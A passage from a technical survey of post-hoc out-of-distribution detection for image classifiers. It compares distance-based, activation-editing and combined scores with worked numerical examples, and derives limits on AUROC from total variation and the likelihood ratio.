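KNN has to store the training features and search them to score each image. For ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-50, these are 1.2 million vectors of 2,048 numbers, which take up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number, whereas the class averages and covariance matrix of the Mahalanobis score need about 25 megabytes. KNN also gives every direction the same weight, so the most variable directions contribute most to the distance, whether or not they help to detect OOD images.

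Scaling the vectors to length 1 has a further effect. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between them, so KNN then depends only on angles. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use angles without storing the training set. Their detector keeps only the class averages, and its score is the largest cosine similarity between the test features and any of them:

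*s*(*x*) = maxₖ cos(*μ*ₖ, *z*).

Apart from a constant, the logit of class *k* is the length of the class's weight vector, times the length of the feature vector *z*, times the cosine of the angle between them. The maximum logit can therefore be high for an OOD image with a long feature vector, even when its direction matches no class well. Cosine similarity ignores length. If a class average is (3,4), the features (6,8) have a similarity of 1, although they are 5 units away. The features (4,3) are only 1.4 units away but have a similarity of 0.96. The method assumes that length is of little use for telling whether an image is OOD, and it can't detect OOD images whose features differ from a class average only in length.

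On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the cosine score had an average FPR@95 of 41.8%, compared with 42.3% for KNN and 55.4% for Mahalanobis. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, Nguyen and colleagues report that the cosine score's average was 15.43 percentage points below KNN's 54.3%. Using class averages seems to matter more than removing vector length. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the standard output score had an AUROC of 0.803. Replacing it with cosine similarity to the classifier's weight vectors lowered the AUROC to 0.750, while cosine similarity to the class averages raised it to 0.891.

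### Distance to the decision boundaries

Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, measure how far the features would have to move before the classifier changed its answer. Their detector, fDBD, needs little beyond the classifier's own weights. If the network predicts class *ŷ*, the estimated distance to the boundary with class *c* is

*D*(*z*, *c*) = (*f*_ŷ − *f*_c) / ‖*w*_ŷ − *w*_c‖,

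where *f* is a logit and *w* is the weight vector of a class. With a logit gap of 6 and weight vectors 2 units apart, the boundary is 3 units away. The true distance can't be smaller than this estimate, and for the nearest boundary the two are equal.

Liu and Qin found that ID features tend to lie farther from the boundaries than OOD features. But for both groups, this distance also grows as the features move away from the mean of the training features. So they average *D* over all the other classes and divide by the distance from *z* to that mean. The detector stores nothing else from the training features. An image with an average boundary distance of 3 that lies 4 units from the mean scores 0.75, while one with an average boundary distance of 4 that lies 10 units from the mean scores 0.4.

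For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Liu and Qin measured an average FPR@95 of 31.1% for fDBD, 33.7% for KNN, 36.4% for Mahalanobis and 60.8% for MSP. fDBD took 0.53 milliseconds per image, the same as MSP, compared with 1.95 for KNN and 2.83 for Mahalanobis.

fDBD is fast because it reuses the logits, but this also means it shares the weaknesses of output scores. Two images with the same logits get different scores only if their distances from the mean differ. If a network confidently places an OOD image in a known class, the logit gaps are large and the score tends to be high.

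### The residual outside the main subspace

The features of ID images usually vary a lot in some directions and very little in the rest. Virtual-logit matching (ViM) uses the training features to find the main subspace, which contains the directions in which they vary most. It splits a new image's features into a part inside that subspace and a residual outside it, then combines the length of the residual with information from the logits. The assumption is that OOD images have longer residuals than ID images.

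With three features, the ID images might all lie within about 0.05 units of a plane. An OOD image could sit 0.5 units above the plane, directly over many ID images. A score that uses only positions within the plane would miss it, but its residual, the distance from the plane, would be ten times the usual size. If an OOD image lay in the plane, its residual would be ordinary, and ViM would have to rely on the logits to detect it.

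Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, argue that a large main part can make KNN insensitive to the residual. They link this to neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to shrink towards a single point late in training. The main subspace held 28 times as much variance as the rest in a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and 490 times as much in one trained on CIFAR-100.

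D-KNN computes one nearest-neighbour distance for the part of a feature vector inside the main subspace and another for the residual outside it. It then expresses each distance as a number of standard deviations above the ID average and takes the mean of the two. Suppose the typical ID distances are 1 inside the subspace and 0.05 outside, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.01. An OOD image with distances of 1 and 0.1 looks ordinary when the parts are combined directly, because its total distance is 1.005, compared with 1.001 for a typical ID image. When the parts are measured separately, its residual distance is five standard deviations above the ID average.

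All the published figures for D-KNN come from the paper that proposed it. On CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet, D-KNN reduced the average FPR@95 from KNN's 36.8% to 26.7%. In the same setup, with handwritten digits as the out-of-distribution data, it reduced the rate from 31.3% to 2.3%, but the energy score also accepted almost none of the digits. On CIFAR-10, D-KNN's average of 17.5% was only slightly better than ViM's 18.4%. On ImageNet-1K, it averaged 54.6%, which was better than KNN's 57.1% but worse than the 53.6% of ReAct, a method that limits large activations before computing the output score.

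Peng and colleagues also report that the AUROC for images corrupted by Gaussian noise rose from 0.797 with MSP, their baseline, to 0.949, but KNN had already reached 0.934. Gaussian noise is also a covariate shift, so a detector of new classes should accept the noisy images. Peng and colleagues prove that errors vanish as the ID distances become less variable, but the proof assumes a fixed gap between the average ID and OOD distances. It therefore gives no guarantee for OOD images whose features overlap with those of ID images.

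### Bounding boxes

Yahiaoui and colleagues' method stores more than the Mahalanobis score but less than KNN. It divides the training images of each class into clusters, about 70 for a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images. For each cluster, it records the smallest and largest value of every feature, which define a box. At test time, it counts how many of the new image's feature values fall outside each box of the predicted class and takes the lowest count. If a box has the ranges 0 to 1 and 2 to 5, an image with the values 1.3 and 4 has a count of 1 for that box. Another version adds up how far the values fall outside their ranges, which is 0.3 here.

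The boxes don't require Gaussian classes, but they limit each feature separately. Suppose two features are always equal among the ID images of a cluster and range from 0 to 10. An OOD image with values 0 and 10 breaks that pattern but still lies inside the box. The Mahalanobis score would detect it, because the covariance matrix records how the two features vary together. Smaller clusters make such misses less likely, but the limits of each box then depend on fewer images.

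Yahiaoui and colleagues measured their own method but appear to have taken results for the other scores from the OpenOOD leaderboard and the original papers. Using only penultimate-layer features, the boxes did about as well as KNN, with a near-OOD AUROC of 0.900 on CIFAR-10 (0.906 for KNN) and 0.796 on CIFAR-100 (0.802 for KNN). The default version also monitors convolutional layers, which mainly helped with far-OOD images.

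On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, the counting version had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.755, slightly below MSP's 0.760. Averaging the counts for all the classes, weighted by the classifier's probabilities, raised it to 0.786. This beat the relative Mahalanobis score's 0.770 but not the 0.814 of SCALE, which rescales activations. Much of the weighted version's advantage therefore came from information about the classifier's outputs. The weighted version did best on transformers, with 0.823 on ViT-B/16, where the relative Mahalanobis score had 0.801.

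### Choosing directions without OOD data

Every method in this family must weight each direction using only ID data. Mahalanobis distance makes each direction contribute equally, on average, to the scores of ID images, whether or not that direction helps detect OOD images. This can make detection worse when there are many directions.

Suppose the 768 features of a ViT-B/16 vary along 768 uncorrelated directions, with a normal distribution along each. The squared Mahalanobis distances of ID images then average 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. If OOD images are shifted by five standard deviations in one direction and match ID images in the others, their squared distances are only 25 higher on average, and the AUROC would be about 0.67. A score that used only the shifted direction would have an AUROC above 0.999, but nobody can identify that direction from the ID images alone.

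In Peng and colleagues' tests of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the best choice of score depended strongly on the OOD data. The table gives FPR@95 in per cent. ImageNet-O contains photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers.

| Score | iNaturalist | NINCO | Textures | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 53.9 | 60.9 | 67.1 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 94.2 | 70.9 | 44.8 | 67.1 |
| KNN | 62.6 | 42.5 | 11.9 | 64.9 |
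| fDBD | 41.0 | 41.6 | 38.1 | 100.0 |
| ViM | 72.6 | 48.9 | 15.2 | 85.0 |
| D-KNN | 47.0 | 40.5 | 15.9 | 74.5 |

ViM accepted far fewer Textures images than MSP did, but more iNaturalist images. Giving the residual more influence, as D-KNN does, improved results over KNN on iNaturalist but worsened them on Textures and ImageNet-O. fDBD and MSP both accepted every ImageNet-O image, which is consistent with fDBD's dependence on the logits.

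Li and colleagues tested the problem more directly by using OOD images to choose the directions. For a small transformer, they kept only the 32 directions along which a mixture of ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD features varied most, then computed the Mahalanobis score from those. This improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. Across four networks, choosing the number of directions separately for each OOD dataset raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are also meant to reduce the influence of unhelpful directions, but they rely on ID data to find them, and it isn't possible to tell from ID data how a future OOD image will differ.

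## Does changing the activations or combining scores help?

Energy and the distance scores each use only part of the information in the features. Some methods try to use more of it by editing the features before computing an output score. Others combine several scores into one.

### Clipping, pruning and rescaling

The methods in this group edit either the activations (the individual values in a feature vector) or the weights of the classification layer. They then compute new logits and usually use the energy of those logits as the score.

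ReAct limits large activations by replacing each activation *z*ᵢ with min(*z*ᵢ, *c*), where *c* is a constant. It does this because OOD images often produce a few abnormally high activations, which can raise a logit as much as many moderate ones do. Suppose a class has a weight of 1 on each of three features, so its logit is their sum. An ID image with features (2, 2, 2) has a logit of 6, and an OOD image with features (0, 0, 7) has a logit of 7, so the OOD image looks more familiar. Clipping at 2.5 corrects the order by leaving the ID image's logit at 6 and lowering the OOD image's to 2.5. But if the OOD image also has features (2, 2, 2), the two images get the same score at every value of *c*.

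DICE measures how much each weight in the classification layer contributes to its class's logit, averaged over the ID training data, and sets the weights with the smallest contributions to zero. If a class has a weight of 1 on a feature that averages 0.1 on ID images, removing that weight lowers the class's logit by about 0.1 on average for ID images, but by 7 for an OOD image whose activation on that feature is 7.

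ASH prunes the activations of each image separately, keeping only the largest and setting the rest to zero. One version then multiplies the remaining activations by exp(*r*), where

*r* = (sum of all the activations) / (sum of the largest activations).

SCALE multiplies by the same factor but doesn't prune. The ratio *r* is close to 1 when a few large activations make up most of the total, and higher when the total is spread over many features. Rescaling therefore helps if activation is spread more widely in ID images than in OOD images. The table shows the result of each edit on the two images above, with one of the three activations counted as "largest".

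| Edit | ID image (2, 2, 2) | OOD image (0, 0, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 |
| ReAct, clipping at 2.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| ASH, pruning only | 2 | 7 |
| ASH, pruning and rescaling | 40.2 | 19.0 |
| SCALE | 120.5 | 19.0 |

Pruning alone makes the error worse here, and the rescaling corrects it. Real networks can behave similarly. Regmi (2026), in *AdaSCALE*, notes that SCALE left out the pruning because it harmed detection. In Regmi's tests of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD AUROC was 0.645 for plain energy, 0.688 for ReAct, 0.713 for ASH and 0.742 for SCALE.

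These gains depend on the network. In *CADRef*, Ling, Chang and colleagues averaged AUROC over six OOD datasets for networks trained on ImageNet-1K. DICE scored higher than energy with a ResNet-50 (0.825 against 0.799) but much lower with the transformer Swin-B (0.458 against 0.632). The rescaling version of ASH scored 0.901 with the ResNet-50 and 0.181 with the transformer ViT-B/16. Reversing the sign of the score on the ViT-B/16 would have given 0.819, so the transformer's features did contain a usable difference, but in the opposite direction from the one ASH relies on.

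*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) starts from an assumed distribution of OOD activations and derives the edit that best separates it from the ID distribution, with a penalty for keeping irrelevant information. The resulting edit prunes small activations when the OOD distribution has heavier tails (extreme values are more common), and clips large ones when the penalty is strong, which suits noisier OOD data. Because the best edit depends on the OOD distribution, using a fixed rule such as ReAct or ASH amounts to guessing what the OOD data will look like.

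### Adapting the scaling to each image

SCALE counts the same percentage of activations as "largest" in every image. Regmi's method, AdaSCALE, changes that percentage according to a separate estimate of how likely the image is to be OOD. The estimate comes from a slightly altered copy of the image:

1. AdaSCALE picks the 5% of pixel values that have the least influence on the predicted class's logit and shifts each by a small amount. Picking them at random works about as well.
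2. It runs the copy through the network and adds up how far the top 1% of the original activations have moved. Large activations tend to move more for OOD images than for ID images.
3. It multiplies this total by 10 and adds a second term, the sum of the copy's activations at the positions of the original's top 5%. The second term tends to be higher for ID images, so it tempers the estimate.
4. It ranks the result against those of a held-out set of ID images and uses the rank to set the percentile above which an activation counts as "largest".

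Suppose the percentile can range from 60 to 90. An image whose estimate exceeds those of 80% of ID images gets a percentile of 66, while one whose estimate exceeds those of only 10% gets 87. A higher percentile leaves fewer activations in the denominator of *r*, so images that are likely ID get a larger boost.

Regmi tested AdaSCALE on eight ImageNet-1K networks and compared it with OptFS, the earlier method with the best average. AdaSCALE lowered the average FPR@95 from 71.9% to 61.2% on near-OOD data and from 38.3% to 30.0% on far-OOD data, or by about 11 and 8 percentage points. Regmi reports these reductions as relative improvements of 14.94% and 21.67%. The near-OOD and far-OOD figures come from different versions of AdaSCALE, one of which rescales the logits instead of the activations, but the versions differ by less than a point on average.

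AdaSCALE was not the best method in every setup. A smoothed form of clipping had the lowest near-OOD FPR@95 on Swin-B, and OptFS had the lowest far-OOD FPR@95 on ViT-B/16. On CIFAR-100, plain MSP accepted fewer near-OOD images than AdaSCALE did. Regmi tuned both ends of the percentile range for each setup, though tuning only the upper end still gave averages of 62.3% and 32.7%. AdaSCALE takes 2.9 times as long as SCALE, or 1.6 times as long with randomly chosen pixels.

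### When does an edit improve the ranking?

An edit can raise the scores of ID images without improving detection, because it may raise the scores of OOD images by more. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give an exact account of the effect on AUROC. Take every pair of one ID and one OOD image. An edit corrects a pair if the ID image scores higher only after the edit, and spoils it if the ID image scores higher only before. When no scores are tied,

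change in AUROC = share of pairs corrected − share of pairs spoiled.

This follows from the definition of AUROC as the share of pairs in the right order, since a pair that keeps its order adds the same amount before and after the edit. If an edit corrects two of 16 pairs and spoils three, the AUROC falls by 1/16. When there are ties, the formula must also add half the change in the share of tied pairs. A correctly ordered pair that becomes a tie then lowers the AUROC by half as much as one that is reversed.

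Wang and Xiao also prove that no edit can guarantee an improvement on all data. Suppose the original score *s* ranks some input *x* above another input *y*, and the edited score *s*′ doesn't. If the ID distribution always produces *x* and the OOD distribution always produces *y*, the only possible pair is (*x*, *y*), so the AUROC of *s* is 1. The edit lowers it to 0 if *s*′ ranks *y* higher, or to 0.5 if *s*′ ties them.

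An edit that never lowers the AUROC must therefore preserve the order of any two inputs with different scores. It can then raise the AUROC only by separating tied inputs, but this can also lower it. If *x* and *y* were tied and the edit scores *x* higher, the AUROC falls from 0.5 to 0 for data in which *y* is ID and *x* is OOD.

The earlier clipping example illustrates the theorem. If the labels are swapped, so that (0, 0, 7) is the ID image and (2, 2, 2) is the OOD image, the ID image correctly has the higher original logit, 7 versus 6. Clipping at 2.5 reduces the ID logit to 2.5 and leaves the OOD logit at 6, which reverses the order. Clipping improves detection only to the extent that real ID and OOD images resemble the original example more often than the swapped one.

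Distributions that always produce one input are artificial, and the theorem doesn't rule out an edit that helps on every dataset people care about. To see whether the problem arises with real networks, Wang and Xiao tested a rule that scales each feature vector to length 1 and pulls it towards stored training features of the class it most resembles. The rule moves the vector in five small steps and keeps the highest similarity reached, so no image's score can fall.

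They chose this rule and the number of steps on one part of an ImageNet-1K validation set. On a separate part, the rule raised the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.729. They then applied it unchanged to networks trained on three other datasets, each with its own stored features. The AUROC fell in all nine runs, three per dataset, by an average of 1.43 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.42 on CIFAR-100 and 0.56 on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. In one CIFAR-10 run, the rule corrected the ranking of 0.57% of pairs but made 2.17% wrong that had been right, which accounts for the drop in AUROC from 0.892 to 0.876.

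Wang and Xiao ruled out the explanation that the rule had pulled features towards the wrong class, because the most similar class among the candidates considered never changed across 20,205 combinations of image and run. Overfitting to the particular ImageNet images isn't the explanation either, because the gain held on images not used to choose the rule. A second rule, which pulled features towards several classes at once, showed the opposite pattern, losing 5.8 points on ImageNet-1K but gaining 0.7 on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100. Choosing between the rules on ImageNet-1K therefore favoured the worse rule for both CIFAR datasets. The evidence is limited, because all these tests used validation data, with a single substitute OOD dataset for each benchmark.

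For small edits, Wang and Xiao show which pairs decide the outcome. Let *M* be the ID image's score minus the OOD image's score, and let *U* be the rate at which the edit changes *M* as its strength *η* increases from zero. Under some smoothness conditions,

d(AUROC)/d*η* = *p*(0) · E[*U* | *M* = 0],

where *p*(0) is the density of pairs with equal scores. A small edit can only reverse pairs whose scores are already close, so the average of *U* among those pairs gives the direction of the change. The average over all pairs can be misleading, because it includes many pairs that are too far apart to switch.

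They tested this by shifting the features slightly away from the nearest class centre. Among the 5% of pairs with the closest scores, the average change had the same sign as the change in AUROC in 14 of 15 runs. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, the average over all pairs indicated an improvement, but the mean AUROC fell by less than 0.03 points. The 15 runs covered only five combinations of network and dataset and shared many images, so they are not independent. The test also needs OOD validation images, and its result may not hold for other kinds of OOD images.

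### Combining scores

Output scores and distance scores can make different mistakes. An OOD image may get a confident prediction but have features far from every class average. Putting the two scores on a common scale and adding them lets the large distance outweigh the confidence.

Li and colleagues tested the sum of a Mahalanobis score and MSP. On Textures, the sum did better than either score alone for some networks. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, it had no clear advantage. ViM, which also combines features and logits, didn't consistently beat Mahalanobis or MSP either. Adding two scores doesn't help if both miss the same OOD images, and it can make detection worse if one score is much worse than the other.

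Ling and colleagues' method, CADRef, combines the two kinds of information more selectively. It starts with a simpler score, CARef, which measures how far the features *z* lie from the average features *μ* of the predicted class, relative to the size of *z*:

*E*(*x*) = Σᵢ |*z*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ| / Σᵢ |*z*ᵢ|.

CADRef then splits this sum in two. The positive part, *E*₊, contains the deviations that raise the predicted class's logit, and the negative part, *E*₋, contains those that lower it. It divides the first by the image's own energy score *S* and the second by the average energy score of the training images, *S̄*. (*S* is the negative energy, so it is higher for familiar images.) The final score is

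−(*E*₊/*S* + *E*₋/*S̄*).

Suppose the class average is (2, 2, 2), every weight is 1, and an image has features (1, 2, 4). The deviations are −1, 0 and 2, and the features sum to 7, so *E*₊ is 2/7 and *E*₋ is 1/7. With an energy score of 7 and a training average of 6, the final score is about −0.065. An image with the same *E*₊ and *E*₋ but a lower energy score would have a lower final score, because *E*₊ would get more weight.

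The split came from comparing CARef's two parts. On a DenseNet-201, with photographs of scenes as the OOD data, the AUROC was 0.842 for CARef, 0.861 for the negative part alone and 0.715 for the positive part alone. Dividing the positive part by the energy score raised its AUROC to 0.891, and adding the negative part back raised it only to 0.892.

Across seven ImageNet-1K networks and six OOD datasets, CADRef averaged an AUROC of 0.882, compared with 0.849 for OptFS, the best earlier method that Ling and colleagues tested. CARef alone reached 0.877, so most of the gain came from measuring distance to the predicted class's average, and the energy score added about half a percentage point.

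*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, by Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), takes a more general approach. They began with 28 existing scores and searched for groups of up to four that work well together. They also compared four ways of merging the scores:

- A majority vote gives each score its own threshold and rejects an image if at least half of the scores reject it.
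- An empirical distribution finds the share of ID images that look no more unusual than the new image on any of the scores. The higher this share, the more likely the image is to be OOD.
- A copula does much the same with a fitted formula that describes how the scores vary together.
- Centre-outward quantiles define regions around the bulk of the ID scores and reject images that fall outside a chosen region.

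Combining scores helped most on near-OOD data for ImageNet-200, where the AUROC rose from 0.838 for the best single score to 0.883 for the best combination. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, it rose only from 0.907 to 0.911, and some combinations did slightly worse than the best single score. Combining more than four scores brought no further improvement and sometimes lowered the AUROC. The best combinations usually mixed different kinds of score, such as KNN and energy, and varied between benchmarks.

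Novello and colleagues fitted the merging rules on ID data alone, but they chose the groups of scores using half of the images from each OOD benchmark and reported results on the other half. The choice could therefore favour scores that suit those datasets, and Lee and Kang found that tuning on the target dataset inflates results, more so for flexible fits. In a second experiment, Novello and colleagues chose the groups using separate datasets as substitute outliers. Many of those groups still achieved a combination of near-OOD and far-OOD results that no single score matched. Some of the benefit therefore carries over to other OOD data, but the search still requires outliers.

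### Averaging over many classification layers

Another method, the Bayesian last layer, keeps the features fixed but replaces the single classification layer with a range of plausible ones. It starts with a prior distribution over the layer's weights and updates it using the training data. The resulting posterior distribution gives more probability to weights that fit the data well. To classify an image, the method averages the class probabilities over the posterior.

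Averaging the predictions of several plausible layers could help because the layers may disagree about an unfamiliar image. Suppose two equally plausible layers give an OOD image probabilities of 0.98 and 0.30 for "truck". Their average is 0.64, so the image scores much lower than with the first layer alone.

Li and colleagues trained a new linear layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from a frozen ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K. They approximated the posterior over the layer's weights with a Gaussian and used the MSP of the averaged probabilities as the score. As they added ID training data, OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary layer with a single set of weights.

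With little training data, the posterior covers many different layers, and their disagreement lowers confidence away from the training images. More data narrows the range of plausible layers until they all give nearly the same prediction. In the example, both might then give the OOD image a probability of about 0.95. The disagreement measures uncertainty about the boundaries between known classes, and reducing that uncertainty doesn't make new classes any less likely to appear. Li and colleagues' experiment used three classes and an approximate posterior over one layer, so it doesn't show how quickly the effect would appear in a larger classifier.

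### Recovering information and adding it

The results for ReAct, SCALE and CADRef support the claim that simpler scores leave out useful information. On Regmi's ResNet-50, replacing energy with SCALE raised the near-OOD AUROC by almost 10 percentage points without changing the network or its features, so the features already contained the information behind that gain.

Clipping, pruning and rescaling activations can make the difference between ID and OOD images easier for a score to use, but they can't separate images whose features coincide. Mondal and colleagues describe detection as a chain in which whether the input is ID or OOD affects the image, the image determines the features, and the features determine the edited features. The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, implies that no step in this chain can add information about where the input came from, so editing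 the features can't restore a difference that the feature extractor has removed.

The same limit applies to combined scores and to the Bayesian last layer. They may use class averages, stored training features or many sets of weights, but these don't change between test images, so images with identical features still get the same score. Li and colleagues say that methods combining features and logits can't help when ID and OOD features are indistinguishable.

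AdaSCALE can get around this limit because it also runs an altered copy of the image through the network. Changing the pixels of two images with the features (2, 2, 2) might give (2, 2, 1.9) for one and (2, 1, 3) for the other. On Regmi's ResNet-50, the size of this shift in features had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.723 as a score by itself, so it carries information about whether an image is OOD. To get the missing information, some other methods use statistics taken before pooling, the step that averages the network's spatial maps into a single feature vector.

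## What is the best any score can do when features overlap?

Images with identical features get identical scores, but the features of ID and OOD data usually overlap only partly. Some regions of feature space contain both kinds of image, and others contain mostly one. The two feature distributions then set an exact limit on how well any score computed from the features can separate ID from OOD images.

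### Overlap in inputs, features and scores

ID and OOD data can overlap as inputs, as features and as scores:

- Inputs overlap when the same image could come from either distribution. This shouldn't happen with new classes, but test sets contain mistakes, such as the ImageNet-1K objects in SSB-hard. If 40% of the OOD images in a test were truly indistinguishable from ID images, even a detector that ranked all the others perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8.
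- Features overlap when the extractor gives the same features to different images.
- Scores overlap when the formula gives the same number to different features, as MSP does for any features that lead to the logits (5, 1, 0) and (10, 6, 5).

Overlap in the inputs carries over to the features and then to the score, and the network and the score formula can each add more. A better formula can remove only the overlap that the old formula added. Reducing overlap in the features requires a different network or information from outside the features, and no network can remove overlap in the inputs.

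In the extreme case, the extractor discards everything that separates ID from OOD inputs. Suppose each input has two coordinates, *u* and *v*, where *u* follows the same bell curve for ID and OOD inputs, and *v* is always 1 for ID inputs and −1 for OOD inputs. Using *v* as the score gives an AUROC of 1. Now suppose the extractor keeps *u* and drops *v*, which can happen when *v* doesn't help to tell the training classes apart. ID and OOD features then have the same distribution, and so does any score computed from them. Every such score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts 95% of OOD inputs.

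### Why processing can't add a difference

The total variation distance (TV) measures how different two distributions are. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it as the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any single event. An event is any yes-or-no statement about the data, such as "the first feature is above 3". If that statement is true of 70% of ID images and 20% of OOD images, TV is at least 0.5. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same values. It also equals one minus the area that lies under both density curves. Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) call this area the overlap index in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index*.

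This definition leads to a short proof of the data-processing inequality, the result behind the claim that editing features can't restore a lost difference. Every event about the features is also an event about the images, because "the first feature is above 3" is true of some images and false of the rest. The reverse doesn't hold, since images with the same features can differ in other ways. The images therefore allow at least as many events as the features do, and the largest difference in probability can't be smaller for them. The same reasoning applies to the step from features to score, so

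TV(scores) ≤ TV(features) ≤ TV(images).

In the example, TV is 1 for the inputs, because the event "*v* is positive" has probability 1 for ID and 0 for OOD. It is 0 for the features, because *u* alone doesn't determine whether *v* is positive. The same rule holds for other measures of difference. *The Quality of the Covariance Selection Through Detection Problem and AUC Bounds* (2016) uses it for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be larger for a statistic than for the data used to compute it.

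Extracting features can't raise the best achievable AUROC, because any score computed from the features is also a score computed from the image, with the extractor as its first step. This assumes that we can find the best score in each case. In practice, an extractor often makes detection easier, because a simple formula can measure a difference in the features that only a very complicated formula could measure in the pixels.

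### The likelihood ratio

Suppose we knew the density of the features for ID images, *p*(*z*), and for OOD images, *q*(*z*). The best score would then be the likelihood ratio,

*L*(*z*) = *p*(*z*)/*q*(*z*),

which is high where ID images are relatively common.

Suppose a detector accepts a region with a likelihood ratio of 2 and rejects another with a ratio of 5, and each contains 10% of ID images. The first region then contains 5% of OOD images and the second only 2%. Swapping the regions leaves ID acceptance unchanged and cuts OOD acceptance by three percentage points. Once the detector accepts the regions with the highest ratios, no swap can improve it. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and it holds at every rate of ID acceptance. The likelihood ratio therefore gives the lowest possible FPR@95 and the highest possible AUROC. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009)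 states that the likelihood ratio's ROC curve "dominates" that of any other score.

*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) points out that any strictly increasing function of the ratio performs as well as the ratio itself, because it ranks inputs in the same order. One such function is the probability that an input with features *z*, drawn from a mixture of ID and OOD inputs, is ID. Probes estimate this probability, so researchers use them to measure how much information the features contain.

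### A bound from total variation

TV alone gives a simple upper bound on AUROC. For a given threshold, let *t* be the share of ID images that the detector accepts and *f* the share of OOD images that it accepts. Acceptance is an event, so *t* − *f* can't exceed TV. Every ROC curve plots *t* against *f*, so it must stay on or below the line *t* = *f* + TV, which reaches the top of the graph at *f* = 1 − TV.

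The line cuts off a triangle in the top left corner. Two of its sides have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting this from the whole square gives

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The same line limits FPR@95, which can't be lower than 0.95 − TV.

Some distributions reach the AUROC bound. In the first graph-paper drawing, half of the ID points coincided with half of the OOD points and the rest stood apart. TV is therefore 0.5 and the bound is 0.875, which is the AUROC the best score achieved. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022), which applies the same limit to privacy attacks, also constructs a pair of distributions that attains it. So no formula that uses only TV can give a tighter bound that holds for every pair of distributions.

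But most pairs of ID and OOD distributions don't reach it. Suppose the features take only two values, A and B. ID images have value A 75% of the time, and OOD images have value B 75% of the time. TV is again 0.5, but the best AUROC is only 0.75. In 56.25% of image pairs, the ID image has A and the OOD image has B, and 37.5% are ties, which count half. So two problems can have the same TV but different best AUROCs.

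The bound is familiar from research on detecting AI-written text, where the two distributions are human and machine text. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) credit it to a 2023 paper by Sadasivan and colleagues. They argue that a detector based on the likelihood ratio attains the bound for any two distributions, and state that the best AUROC is 0.6 when the TV is 0.1.

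That argument holds at one threshold but not at every threshold. A detector that accepts an input whenever *p*(*z*) is greater than *q*(*z*) reaches *t* − *f* = TV, so the best ROC curve touches the line there. To reach the AUROC bound, the curve would have to follow the line all the way to the top of the graph. For a TV of 0.1, the formula gives 0.595, which Chakraborty and colleagues round to 0.6, but the best AUROC for two bell curves of equal width with this TV is 0.571. If the features can take only two values, the best AUROC can be as low as 0.55.

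A score that is 1 where *p*(*z*) is greater than *q*(*z*) and 0 elsewhere has an AUROC of (1 + TV)/2, so the best AUROC lies between this value and the upper bound. Both limits approach 1 as TV does, so the main conclusion of Chakraborty and colleagues still holds. They show that if the two distributions differ at all, TV approaches 1 as a detector gets more independent samples from the same source. Detection can therefore become nearly perfect even when single samples are hard to tell apart.

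An exact formula for the best AUROC also exists, but it compares pairs of inputs. Imagine that someone receives one ID and one OOD input in random order and must say which is which. The best possible success rate in this game is the best possible AUROC. The game amounts to telling the order (ID, OOD) from the order (OOD, ID), so

best AUROC = 1/2 + TV(*P* × *Q*, *Q* × *P*)/2,

where *P* × *Q* is the distribution of a pair whose first member is ID and second member OOD. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* attributes the link between AUROC and these pairs to work by Torgersen from 1991. *Feature Cross Search via Submodular Optimization* (2021) derives the same relationship and uses it to choose useful combinations of features.

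### A worked example with two bell curves

Suppose an image has a single feature *x*. For ID images it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and for OOD images it follows N(2,1). The likelihood ratio is

*L*(*x*) = exp(−*x*²/2)/exp(−(*x* − 2)²/2) = exp(2 − 2*x*).

It falls as *x* rises, so no score does better than −*x*. The two densities are equal at *x* = 1. About 84.1% of ID images and 15.9% of OOD images lie below that point, so TV is 0.683. Fu and colleagues quote a formula for bell curves of equal width, which gives an overlap of 0.317, matching 1 − 0.683. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) notes that TV also determines the lowest possible error rate when the two kinds of input are equally common. In this example, that rate is (1 − 0.683)/2, or 15.9%.

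The bound on AUROC is 0.950, but the true maximum is 0.921. An OOD value minus an ID value has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so it is positive with probability Φ(2/√2) = 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Any detector that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts at least 36% of OOD images. Accepting every *x* up to 1.645 achieves this minimum.

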